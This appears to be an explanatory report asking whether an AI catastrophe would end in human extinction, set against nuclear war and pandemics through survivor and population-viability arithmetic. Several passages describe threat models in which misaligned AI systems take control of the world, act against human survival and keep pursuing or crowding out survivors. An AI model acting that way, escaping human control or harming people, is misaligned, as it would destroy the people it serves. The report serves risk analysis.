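# Would the survivors of an AI catastrophe die out? The argument for treating AI as an extinction risk

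## The argument and the terms it uses

Human extinction would mean that no people are left anywhere, which is a much higher threshold than a global disaster. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the many environments they live in, the few who remained would have to be unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and humanity's ability to understand and respond to the threat would have to be inadequate. A large nuclear war or a severe pandemic could kill a great many people and still leave groups of survivors who might grow in number again.

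A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) might end differently. If AI systems had taken control of the world and kept acting against human survival, or without regard to it, survivors of the first wave of deaths would still face whatever had killed the others, and their numbers could shrink until nobody was left. This is the argument for treating AI as an extinction risk even if no AI could kill everyone at once. It concerns what happens after the first deaths, not how likely those deaths are.

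### Degrees of severity

Researchers have no single definition of a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population. The main forecasting studies count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. This report uses that definition from here on.

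Extinction also needs a definition, because some forecasters do not use the word literally. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* points out that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, counted any outcome with fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. If the only survivors were 4,000 people on a temperate island, the tournament would count humanity as extinct, although those people might well have descendants.

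Recovery means that the survivors' numbers stop falling and grow again. It does not require them to rebuild industrial civilisation. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Extinction is one way for that to happen, but an AI that kept a few million humans alive and permanently subjugated would also cause an existential catastrophe, without an extinction.

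Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be morally far worse than the deaths of even 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. That view is partly why 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* discusses survivors. Critics whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites reply that a focus on hypothetical future lives can distract from catastrophes that marginalised peoples already suffer.

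The severity levels combine in a simple identity:

**probability of extinction = probability of catastrophe × conditional extinction probability**

The conditional extinction probability is the chance that humanity dies out, given that a global catastrophe of a certain kind has happened. It deserves separate attention because the hazard most likely to cause a catastrophe may not be the one most likely to cause extinction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that hazard A has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and that 1% of such catastrophes would end in extinction. The probability of extinction from A is then 0.1%. Hazard B has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but half of its catastrophes would end in extinction, so the probability of extinction from B is 0.5%, five times that from A.

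The identity is exact only if every route to extinction passes through a global catastrophe. A slow decline in births over several centuries, with no burst of deaths, would be an exception. The result also depends on how broadly one defines the catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe: people use AI to wage more destructive wars, AI speeds up other dangerous sciences, or people lose control of a highly capable system. In the first two cases, the killing may end with the war or epidemic. A high probability of extinction given loss of control therefore does not carry over to every catastrophe involving AI.

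### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors.
2. Afterwards, the cause of the deaths keeps acting on the survivors, or the survivors are too few, or they have lost their habitat.
3. As a result, deaths outnumber births, and the survivors cannot reverse this.
4. A population in which deaths go on outnumbering births eventually falls to zero.
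5. Therefore the catastrophe ends in extinction, although it did not kill everyone at once.

Premise 4 is close to arithmetic. The dispute is over premises 2 and 3, particularly how bad conditions must be and for how long. The longer those conditions last, the milder they can be and still cause extinction. Suppose that 1% of eight billion people survive, which is 80 million, and that deaths then exceed births by 5% of the population each year. The population would fall to its last person in roughly 350 years. If the bad conditions lasted only ten years, the population would have to shrink by more than four-fifths every year to fall that far.

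Premise 3 also implies that the survivors lack the power to stop their decline. People who are dying out will normally try to stop it by moving, changing what they eat, isolating themselves or fighting back. The premise holds only if none of this works anywhere, since a single group that starts growing again is enough for recovery.

### Two versions of the argument

Premise 2 combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that too few people are left, and the second is that the cause of the catastrophe is still present.

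If a catastrophe leaves too few people, they may die out because of their small numbers alone. A few hundred people scattered over a continent may fail to find partners, or may die in one bad winter, even if the world has become safe again. Eight hundred survivors of a nuclear war would face the same danger from small numbers as eight hundred survivors of an AI takeover, an event in which misaligned AI systems (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) gain effectively all power over the world. On this version of the argument, AI stands out only if it would kill a larger share of people at the start than other disasters would.

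If the cause of a catastrophe is still there, even a large surviving population may be in danger, because scattered groups protect a species much less when one cause can reach them all. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, examined survivors' chances after several kinds of disaster and found direct extinction unlikely in most of them. Her calculations assume that each group survives or dies out independently of the others, and her analysis excludes a second catastrophe. In an invented example, 100 groups each have a 90% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9^100) if their fates are independent, but 90% if a single cause decides the fate of all the groups together.

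Rodriguez acknowledges that the more the groups' fates are correlated, the more her calculations underestimate the risk. Independence is a reasonable approximation for droughts, storms and local epidemics, because a drought in one region doesn't affect other regions. It would be a poor approximation for an AI that operates on every continent, whether it hunts survivors or builds over the land they need. Habitat loss usually belongs with this second version, because permanently uninhabitable land continues to cause deaths after the event that ruined it is over.

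This is the version that sets AI apart from nuclear war and ordinary disease. A nuclear explosion is over in moments, and Rodriguez estimates that the extreme cooling that could follow would last one to ten years. A pathogen runs short of people to infect as survivors become immune or isolate themselves. Nothing comparable would necessarily stop an AI in control of the world, and it could also respond to what the survivors do.

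Threats other than AI could also persist. ÓhÉigeartaigh discusses mirror bacteria, hypothetical synthetic organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. They might escape both predators and immune systems and spread through the environment. Some industrial greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Each possible cause of death therefore needs to be examined for whether it would persist.

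### Minimum viable population

The claim that too few people are left rests on the concept of a minimum viable population, which comes from conservation biology. It is the smallest group likely to persist over many generations despite inbreeding and bad luck. Biologists often estimate it by running many computer simulations of populations of different sizes, with random births, deaths and bad years. They look for the smallest starting size at which the population survives for a set period in, for example, 95% or 99% of runs.

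Small groups face several dangers that barely affect large ones. Partners are more often related, so their children are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant, which lowers fertility and survival. A run of male births or a few deaths in childbirth can end reproduction in a group of twenty, while such chance events average out in a population of millions. One flood or failed harvest can also strike every member of a group that lives in one place. Each loss leaves the group smaller and more exposed to all these dangers, a spiral that biologists call an extinction vortex.

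Estimates of the threshold differ widely. Rodriguez puts it at 100 to 1,000 people, if the sexes are balanced enough. Vermeer (2025), in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, writes of "a few thousand people". Figures in conservation biology are often higher. An analysis of 102 vertebrate populations, cited in *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, found a mean of 7,316 adults and a median of 5,816.

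Part of the disagreement is about what a viable population must be able to do. Under a well-known rule from 1980, a population needs 50 individuals to avoid harm from inbreeding in the short term and 500 to preserve its ability to adapt in the long term. *Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation*, a study of otters, recounts that some geneticists now want to double both numbers, while others consider the old ones sufficient.

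The thresholds in that rule refer to effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate as the real one. It is usually smaller than the head count because real populations include the young, the old and the childless, and some parents have many more offspring than others. According to the freshwater fish study, effective size has averaged only 10 to 11% of the minimum viable head count across 102 species. At that ratio, an effective size of 500 would correspond to around 5,000 living individuals, which explains some of the gap between estimates in the hundreds and estimates in the thousands. Small changes in the simulations' assumptions can also move the threshold considerably, which *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* gives as a reason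 not to plan around a single number.

Inbreeding alone seems to endanger human populations mainly when they are very small. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* simulated Neanderthal populations that started with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 individuals. With the harm from inbreeding set within the range known from modern humans, virtually only the populations of 50 risked dying out from it.

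A population that falls below its threshold has a higher risk of extinction, but extinction is not certain. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews. The roughly 10 million alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but the population grew rapidly. The example is useful for judging the genetic harm from a small founding population. It is less useful for judging other risks, because those founders lived in a functioning society, with markets and neighbours.

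Other species provide a broader test. Smith, Ewen and colleagues (2026), in *Inevitable fates?*, traced all bird and mammal species known to have fallen below 50 wild individuals since 1950, and could assess the outcome for 141. The Mauritius kestrel had four wild birds left in 1974 and now numbers in the hundreds. For 37 of the species, conservationists tried to remove the cause of the decline, for example by controlling predators or restoring habitat. Only two of those 37 went extinct, and in neither case had the effort meaningfully relieved the pressure. Of the 90 species that received no direct help, 33 went extinct and two recovered to 100 or more.

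The two versions of the argument are similar to two paradigms that the ecologist Graeme Caughley distinguished in the 1990s. The small-population paradigm is concerned with the hazards a population faces because it is small, and the declining-population paradigm with the outside pressures that reduce its numbers. *Genetic rescue, the greater prairie chicken and the problem of conservation reliance* lists habitat fragmentation, introduced predators and over-harvesting among those pressures. Caughley wrote that "no instance of extinction by genetic malfunction has been reported", and Smith and colleagues consider the remark still apt. On this record, a cause that remains in place explains extinction better than small numbers alone.

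The comparison has limits. Conservationists chose where to act, and Smith and colleagues could not assign help at random, so the easier cases may have received more of it. The researchers also say their findings do not refute the larger thresholds, which concern survival over centuries. Above all, people outside the population bred the rescued species, fed them and removed their predators, and human survivors would have no such help. That does not show that the survivors would die out, since 55 of the 90 unaided species were still below 100 and had not been declared extinct.

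### Who has made the argument

The worry that an AI might destroy humanity through indifference is well established. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls loss of control the most discussed AI scenario and the one most directly linked to extinction, and gives large-scale modification of the Earth's environment as an example of how it could happen. The narrower claim about survivors is harder to trace because writers tend to make it in passing. Rodriguez's 2020 study clearly states the assumptions that a persistent threat would violate, though it is not about AI.

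Several sources stated the argument explicitly in 2025. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) considers a virus designed with the help of a superhuman AI, and remarks that even a 99% death rate would leave humanity badly exposed to further deaths from war and failed infrastructure. This is close to the first version of the argument, in which the survivors are too few and too weak. In a study quoted by The Sociable, the research organisation RAND similarly suggests that a surviving population could be large enough to be viable and still face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

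Vermeer, who led the RAND work, is sceptical of the second version. He concludes that an AI would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse, without humans to maintain it, and he counts this among the demanding conditions that make extinction hard to bring about. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) replies that once people have lost control, an AI could cause extinction by any means and over any timespan, so the number killed in the first attack matters little. Both agree that the killing would have to continue. They disagree about whether an AI could keep itself running for long enough, and whether its human opponents would by then have any means of stopping it.

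AISafety.info bases its case for extinction on the side effects of an AI's industrial growth rather than on any intention to kill people. Extinction from AI became widely debated by the public in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

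## Nuclear war: what would happen to the survivors

Nuclear war is the standard example of a catastrophe whose cause is temporary. The explosions stop, radioactive fallout decays, and the soot that would cool the planet eventually leaves the atmosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Whether that is right depends on how many people would survive until conditions improved, and on what they would eat until then.

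### Explosions and fallout

About 12,500 nuclear warheads exist today, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s. The United States and Russia hold nearly nine-tenths of today's warheads. A war would probably not use them all. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, uses 2,000 warheads as its scenario for a large war between major powers. The committee of scientists behind the review thought a country was more likely to fire around half of its arsenal than all of it.

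Blast, heat and fire would kill people in and around the targets. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected a war between great powers to strike mainly the Northern Hemisphere. They also pointed out that people live in places nobody is likely to target, such as the Arctic tundra and isolated Pacific islands.

Fallout would reach further. Rodriguez starts from a 1983 estimate that a war with 10,000 megatons of explosive power would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. The American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, so she scales the figure down in proportion, to 7.5% of the hemisphere's land. Billions of people could still live in that area because, by her figures, 95% of humanity lives on 10% of the land. The danger also fades over time, and a reader of her study noted that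 the lethal area differs greatly between the first week and the first year.

Abandoned nuclear power stations could add to the contamination. The world has about 440 civilian reactors, and some depend on backup generators to keep cooling water moving. Rodriguez does not expect widespread meltdowns, and argues that even many meltdowns would spare some regions. Australia, for example, has one reactor and nearly 3 million square miles of land, and the Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles. Her estimates are rough, and the National Academies' committee did not test them because it was not asked to study fallout.

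### Cooling and famine

Smoke would probably kill more people than the explosions. When many fires in a city merge into a firestorm, the rising hot air can carry soot into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years, spread around the globe and block sunlight. Scientists call the result a nuclear winter.

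In climate models, the cooling starts within weeks and is worst two to three years after the war (Jehn 2026, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*). In the simulations of a US–Russian war that Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere, but by 5 to 10°C near the equator and further south. In some scenarios, temperatures fall more than they did in the last glacial maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, according to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). Fish stocks would suffer too, limiting how far fishing could replace lost harvests.

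*Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the most prominent estimate of the famine. It simulates crops and wild fish catches after six hypothetical wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* gives 5 to 47 million tonnes for a war between India and Pakistan, and 150 million for an all-out war between the United States and Russia. The paper estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after an Indian–Pakistani war, and more than 5 billion after a US–Russian one. Even the higher toll would leave roughly a billion or more people alive.

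These figures assume that international food trade stops completely and that people adapt little. Jehn contrasts them with research that assumes trade continues and countries quickly switch to foods that need less warmth or sunlight, such as seaweed, cold-tolerant crops moved to new regions, and protein from microbes grown in tanks. On those assumptions, people could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for the 150-million-tonne scenario.

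Jehn wrote his overview with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), an organisation that develops these foods. He acknowledges that the hopeful version depends on cooperation that nobody has planned. Trade would suffer severely even after a smaller war. Shortages of fertiliser and pesticides could reduce production by up to 70%, partly on top of the losses from cold. Researchers also haven't calibrated their crop models for such dim light. These problems matter greatly for the death toll but much less for extinction, since even the pessimistic model leaves about a billion people alive, a million times a viable population of 1,000.

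Researchers also dispute whether a nuclear winter would happen at all. A team at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, predicts that much less soot would form and spread. In a rebuttal that a reader posted under Rodriguez's study, Robock's group objects that the Los Alamos team modelled a suburb of Atlanta instead of a dense Asian city, ran the fire for only 40 minutes, and left out the heat released by condensing water, which lifts smoke higher. Critics say Robock's group makes overly pessimistic assumptions, and many of the famine studies rely on the same few climate simulations. Jehn describes published views ranging from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed". Both he and the National Academies' committee want several independent models to run the same scenarios. A United Nations panel will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear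 War*.

If the Los Alamos team is correct, more people would survive, so the severe models are the right ones for testing whether humanity could die out.

It is harder to know how long the cold would last. The case for treating nuclear war as a threat that ends rests on Rodriguez's estimate of one to ten years. But Jehn points out that most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years, and the climate could keep changing after that. The National Academies' committee notes that oceans respond slowly, so temperature changes could persist for decades after the smoke clears. It also mentions that extra snow and ice could reflect enough sunlight to bring on long-lasting ice age conditions. People survived the last glacial maximum with stone tools, which suggests that a long cold period would not by itself end humanity. But they had thousands of years to adjust, whereas the survivors of a war would have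 weeks.

Soot would also damage the ozone layer, which would let more ultraviolet radiation through. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet* (2026) uses simulations of a regional and a global war to estimate additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Skin cancer mostly kills people past the age of having children, so it is unlikely to push deaths above births for long.

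### Leftover supplies and the fight over them

Survivors could live for a time on what was left before they had to feed themselves from the land. Rodriguez calls this the grace period, a term she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. Shops and warehouses would still contain food, clothes, medicines and tools, and libraries would still have books on farming. People who had never grown anything could use this time to learn.

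The fewer people survive, the longer the grace period. The world stores about nine months of food. Rodriguez assumes that a nuclear war would destroy 55% of supplies, because about 55% of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to a nuclear alliance. The rest would feed eight billion people for about four months, but 800 million people for more than three years, which is consistent with her own range of one year to a decade or more. For 800,000 survivors, the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least 50 years, so spoilage would become the limit.

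Readers of the study found some of this too optimistic. Food stocks are much lower just before the northern harvest than at the end of the year, and one reader estimated three months' worth instead of six. Another noted that petrol goes bad in three to six months, while Rodriguez expects it to stay usable for five years.

Famine is partly self-limiting, because each death leaves more food for the people who remain. Rodriguez applies the same reasoning to violence. Researchers have found that people tend to cooperate in ordinary disasters, but those people can expect outside help. After a global collapse nobody could, so she expects armed groups to seize supplies and kill or starve their competitors. She thinks the fighting would mostly stop once there was enough for everyone still alive, because continuing would then be more dangerous than sharing.

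One reader replied that wars also come from leaders' ambitions and from the desire for revenge, which would be strong after billions of deaths. Another pointed to the security dilemma, in which two groups that both want peace attack because each fears the other will strike first. Both objections are good reasons to expect more killing than Rodriguez does, but neither explains how the killing would reach everyone. The Second World War, fought by industrial armies, killed about 75 million people. Survivors without fuel or factories would have to find and kill ten times as many, scattered over several continents.

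Rodriguez expects some people in the milder regions to farm throughout the nuclear winter by switching to hardier crops. Elsewhere, survivors would have to fish or produce food in ways that don't depend on warmth until the climate recovered. Normal subsistence farming could then support a large population again. She cites estimates that advanced farming without modern industry could support up to three billion people, compared with around 10 million for hunting and gathering with very primitive tools.

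### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez follows survivors through these stages in three imagined catastrophes. In each, she assumes that civilisation collapses, meaning that nearly all industrial food, water, power, transport and government systems fail worldwide for more than six months. She then asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

She used academic papers, popular books, newspaper articles, Wikipedia and interviews with experts, and added rough calculations of her own. The times she recorded for each question add up to between 13 and 23 hours. Her conclusions are careful judgements rather than measurements, and she describes the result as a first step.

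| Deaths at the start | Survivors at the start | Other damage | Survivors she expects later | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Millions to hundreds of millions | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure damage and severe cooling | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Infrastructure damage and temporary cooling | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

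The case where 50% of people die resembles a moderate pandemic. Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere, but assumes it would as a baseline. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she thinks at least a tenth of those still alive could carry on without global industry, which alone gives more than 50 million people. A critical reader thought even her larger numbers were far too low, because half as many people would need half as much food and could farm the better half of the land.

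Her example of a catastrophe that kills 90% of people is a nuclear war followed by a severe winter. She thinks extinction would be "very unlikely" in this case because the cooling would be uneven and because several experts, including ALLFED's director David Denkenberger, do not expect the population to fall below the minimum viable size. One reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 10% and thought that too high, noting that the 800 million survivors would be about as many people as lived in 1750, and that yields of some major crops have since risen more than sixfold.

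The 99.99% case combines nuclear and biological weapons, which adds the danger that survivors might be too scattered to form viable groups. Rodriguez calculates that if they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire, England, to find another. For groups of 100, the area would be the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. The calculation ignores mountains and seas and assumes that people want to meet. Fear of infection could keep them apart, though she doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid each other for a generation.

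Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% dead, or between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. That estimate leaves out climate damage and ruined infrastructure, so after a nuclear war the threshold would be a larger number of survivors. At 99.99% dead, the survivors would be closer to extinction than "fairly unlikely" suggests, because Rodriguez expects natural disasters and disease to reduce them from 800,000 to tens of thousands, a level at which she says groups become much more vulnerable.

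### Many separate groups

Rodriguez's confidence in all three cases rests partly on her calculation for independent groups. If each of n such groups dies out with probability q, then:

**probability that all groups die out = qⁿ**

The table applies this to 800,000 survivors. The last column uses the highest values of q that Rodriguez finds plausible for groups of that size.

| Number of groups | People in each | Extinction if q = 0.99 | Extinction at Rodriguez's highest q |
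|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | about 1 in 3,000 | no value given |
| 80 | 10,000 | 45% | about 1 in 5,000 (q = 0.9) |
| 8 | 100,000 | 92% | 17% (q = 0.8) |

Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on the number of groups. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, about 69 groups are enough to make humanity as likely to survive as to go extinct. A group's size matters only because it affects q, the group's chance of dying out. A 99% chance is easy to imagine for a hundred people on a cold coast, but hard to imagine for a population of 100,000, because a few hundred survivors would be enough to continue it.

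One reader criticized the starting numbers. For the 50% case, Rodriguez divides all four billion initial survivors into groups, although she expects fighting to reduce them to between 10 and 100 million. The reader suggested first estimating how many people would survive the fighting, then asking whether later problems would kill the rest. The criticism also applies to the 90% case, where her range for the later population goes down to hundreds of thousands, about as few people as in the 99.99% case.

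The correction matters most for small populations. If 40 groups of 1,000 people were left, the formula would give a 67% probability of extinction at q = 0.99, but only 1.5% at q = 0.9. The lower q may be more realistic, because the worst of the fighting and hunger would be over. Still, the estimate is weak evidence, because q is a guess and a small change in it changes the result this much.

### When the groups' fates are linked

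The formula's other weakness is that it assumes each group's survival is independent of the others'. Rodriguez defends this assumption for a nuclear war. She argues that groups would be far apart, would have lost transport, and would differ from one another, as a group of farmers differs from a group of lawyers. But she also names things that all survivors would share, such as the cold, and the shock and distrust that might make cooperation harder.

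It takes only a little of this to change the result. Let c be the probability of an event that kills every group together. The formula becomes:

**probability that all groups die out = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ**

Here q is each group's chance of dying out if the shared event does not happen. If each of the 800 groups still has a 99% overall chance of dying out, but there is a 10% chance of a shared event that kills everyone, the probability of extinction rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 10%. Adding more groups would not help, because the probability of extinction can never fall below c, the chance of the shared event.

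Even if no single event kills every group, their chances of survival can be linked by a shared condition that nobody knows in advance. Suppose that a nuclear winter is equally likely to be harsh or extreme, and that each of 800 groups has a 99% chance of dying out in a harsh winter and a 99.99% chance in an extreme one. Averaging the two chances before applying the formula gives a 1.7% probability of extinction. The correct answer is 46%, because in an extreme winter almost every group fails for the same reason. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real for nuclear war, because scientists disagree about how severe the cooling would be.

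In Rodriguez's account, nuclear winter reaches every group of survivors, but it is much milder in some places and eases before people there run out of ways to survive. That therefore keeps the risk of extinction low more than the number of groups does.

### Lost skills, crowding and a second disaster

People who lack local knowledge can starve in places where others live well. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, whom Rodriguez cites, describes several expeditions of fit, well-equipped European explorers who died this way. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition were stranded in the Arctic and could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia did not know the complicated method for preparing nardoo, a desert plant that slowly deprives the body of vitamin B1 if prepared wrongly.

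Rodriguez replies that survivors would include many farmers, and that the others would have books. She looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved Henrich's explorers and found almost all of it, though this doesn't show that hungry people could learn to use it in time. A nuclear winter would also make some existing knowledge less useful. Jehn cites research that most crops would fall outside their usual climate range, so even experienced farmers might have to plant unfamiliar ones. The loss of skills is a strong reason to expect any particular group of city dwellers to die out, but a much weaker reason to expect everyone to, because subsistence farmers in the milder regions would have the least to relearn.

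Rodriguez concedes that crowding is a more serious concern. If only one region remained habitable, such as part of Australia, a single drought, epidemic or attack could threaten everyone. One group might use a nuclear weapon on another without realising that the fallout would ruin the land for both. She considers such concentration extremely unlikely, but the more survival depends on a few mild regions, the fewer independent groups there are and the less the formula helps.

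Rodriguez's low estimates also leave out any second catastrophe. A reader suggested that some groups might recover the ability to use weapons of mass destruction before anyone restored treaties, chains of command or a balance of power. In that case the collapse of industry would protect survivors for only a few years or decades.

### Island refuges

Rodriguez names Australia and New Zealand first when she considers where farming might continue. Both are far from the likely targets, and the oceans around them lose heat more slowly than land. Jehn also lists research on islands' potential to withstand many effects of a nuclear winter.

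*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines New Zealand under scenarios ranging from a war without nuclear winter to several levels of soot. As a worst case, the researchers assume that all trade ends, even with Australia. They also ignore the milk powder and frozen meat awaiting export, since those would run out. Jehn points to other difficulties, citing studies of island countries' dependence on imported fuel for farming and of New Zealand's dependence on imported medicines. A reader of Rodriguez's study warned that large numbers of refugees could overwhelm the region.

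Such losses could be terrible without coming near extinction. New Zealand has about five million inhabitants. If nine out of ten died, the remaining 500,000 would all be in one country and would not have trouble finding other groups of survivors.

A good refuge also limits how much linked fates can raise the risk of extinction. Humanity dies out only if every group does, so extinction cannot be more likely than the safest group dying out. If New Zealand's survivors had a 5% chance of dying out from all causes, the probability of human extinction would be at most 5%, however closely the fates of the other groups were linked.

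The limit is useful only if the refuge is safe from whatever threatens everyone else. That seems plausible after a nuclear war, because armies would have little reason or ability to keep attacking distant islands. A reader of Rodriguez's study argued that the extinction risk from war comes mainly from possible future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapons, and billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers. Drones that kept searching after the war would threaten the islands too.

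## Pandemics and mirror bacteria: when isolation protects survivors

Isolation would help survivors much more in a pandemic than in a nuclear winter, when the cold would reach them anyway. A virus that passes from person to person cannot reach a group that has no contact with infected people, and it disappears when it runs out of people to infect. A germ that could live in soil and water without human hosts would be harder to escape. Biologists have warned that mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet created, might be able to live this way.

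### How an epidemic ends

An epidemic grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other person on average. In simplified form, that average is:

**R = c × p × s**

Here c is the number of people someone meets while infectious, p is the chance of infecting a susceptible person at each meeting, and s is the share of those people who are susceptible. Suppose c is 20 and p is 0.2. If everyone is susceptible, R is 4 and the epidemic grows quickly. It starts to shrink once fewer than a quarter of people are susceptible, or once people cut their meetings to fewer than 5.

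In most epidemics, s falls because people recover and become immune. A disease that killed nearly everyone it infected would leave few immune people, so distance would matter more. Deaths would slow it only if the survivors then met fewer people. That would probably happen in a thinly populated countryside, but survivors who crowded into a few camps might meet as many people as before.

Some communities are remote enough to escape a pandemic without doing anything, and others can isolate themselves. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine and recorded no influenza deaths. Neighbouring Western Samoa let passengers land from an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people.

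Isolation has to begin before the disease arrives, which is difficult if people spread it before they feel ill. Isolation is also less reliable against diseases that have another host. Plague lives in rodents, and it kept returning to Europe for centuries after the Black Death. A fungus that has helped wipe out dozens of amphibian species survives in frogs that tolerate it, so it does not die out when a more vulnerable species becomes rare.

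### What past epidemics did

The worst epidemics on record did not come close to ending humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the 1918 influenza killed 1 to 5% of the world's population. He also cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists brought new diseases. The Black Death killed up to half of Europe's people. Europe's population took until about the sixteenth century to recover, but civilisation there did not collapse. Recovery was slower in the Americas, where conquest and forced labour continued alongside disease, yet tens of millions of Indigenous people live there today.

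Disease is also a rare cause of extinction in other species. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, it contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Natural resistance is part of the reason. When the myxoma virus first spread among Australian rabbits in the 1950s, it killed more than 99% of those it infected. The more resistant rabbits survived and bred, milder strains became common, and rabbit numbers partly recovered.

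ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a natural pandemic is very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and he knows of no credible work that describes how one could plausibly do so. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. He finds it more plausible that a pandemic could contribute to extinction alongside other disasters.

### How many people would be left

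People can survive a pandemic by avoiding infection or by recovering from it. If a is the share of people infected and f is the share of infected people who die, then:

**survivors = population × (1 − a × f)**

The table applies this to eight billion people.

| Share infected | Share of infected who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 800 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.99% | 100% | 800,000 |
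| 99.99% | 99.99% | 1.6 million |
| 99.9999% | 99.9999% | 16,000 |

The first row uses a fatality rate of about 90%, roughly the highest known for any disease that passes readily between people (the Zaire type of Ebola). Even a disease that infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 800,000 people alive. To leave fewer than 8,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, with fewer than one person in a million escaping infection or recovering.

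Eight hundred thousand survivors is at least ten times the number at which Rodriguez guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not. These survivors would also be better off than those in her case of combined nuclear and biological war, because a pandemic leaves buildings, farmland and the climate intact.

Humanity would have better prospects if people survived through isolation than if the same number survived through resistance to the disease. If one person in 10,000 recovered, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and most villages would have none. The survivors would have to find each other and learn to feed themselves. Many of those who survived because they lived in remote places would still have their families, neighbours and usual sources of food.

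### Deliberate attacks

The historical record is less reassuring about an attacker who wants to kill everyone. A natural outbreak misses some communities by chance, whereas an attacker could try to reach them or attack more than once. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that advances in biology may give small groups access to agents capable of causing a global catastrophe.

He expects groups with such aims to be rare, but gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks in the 1990s. The cult wanted to kill everyone except its own several thousand members. Even if it had fully succeeded, the number of survivors would have been roughly in line with estimates of a minimum viable population.

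Estimates of the risk differ greatly. One analysis that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites rates the chance of extinction caused mainly by an engineered agent as "extremely low", but does not rule it out. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century.

The case against Ord's figure is that five conditions would all have to hold. An agent able to kill almost everyone would have to be biologically possible and technically feasible, and somebody would have to produce and use it. Public health measures would then have to fail in every country, and medicine would have to fail too. If each condition had a 30% chance (an invented figure) of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be about 0.24%.

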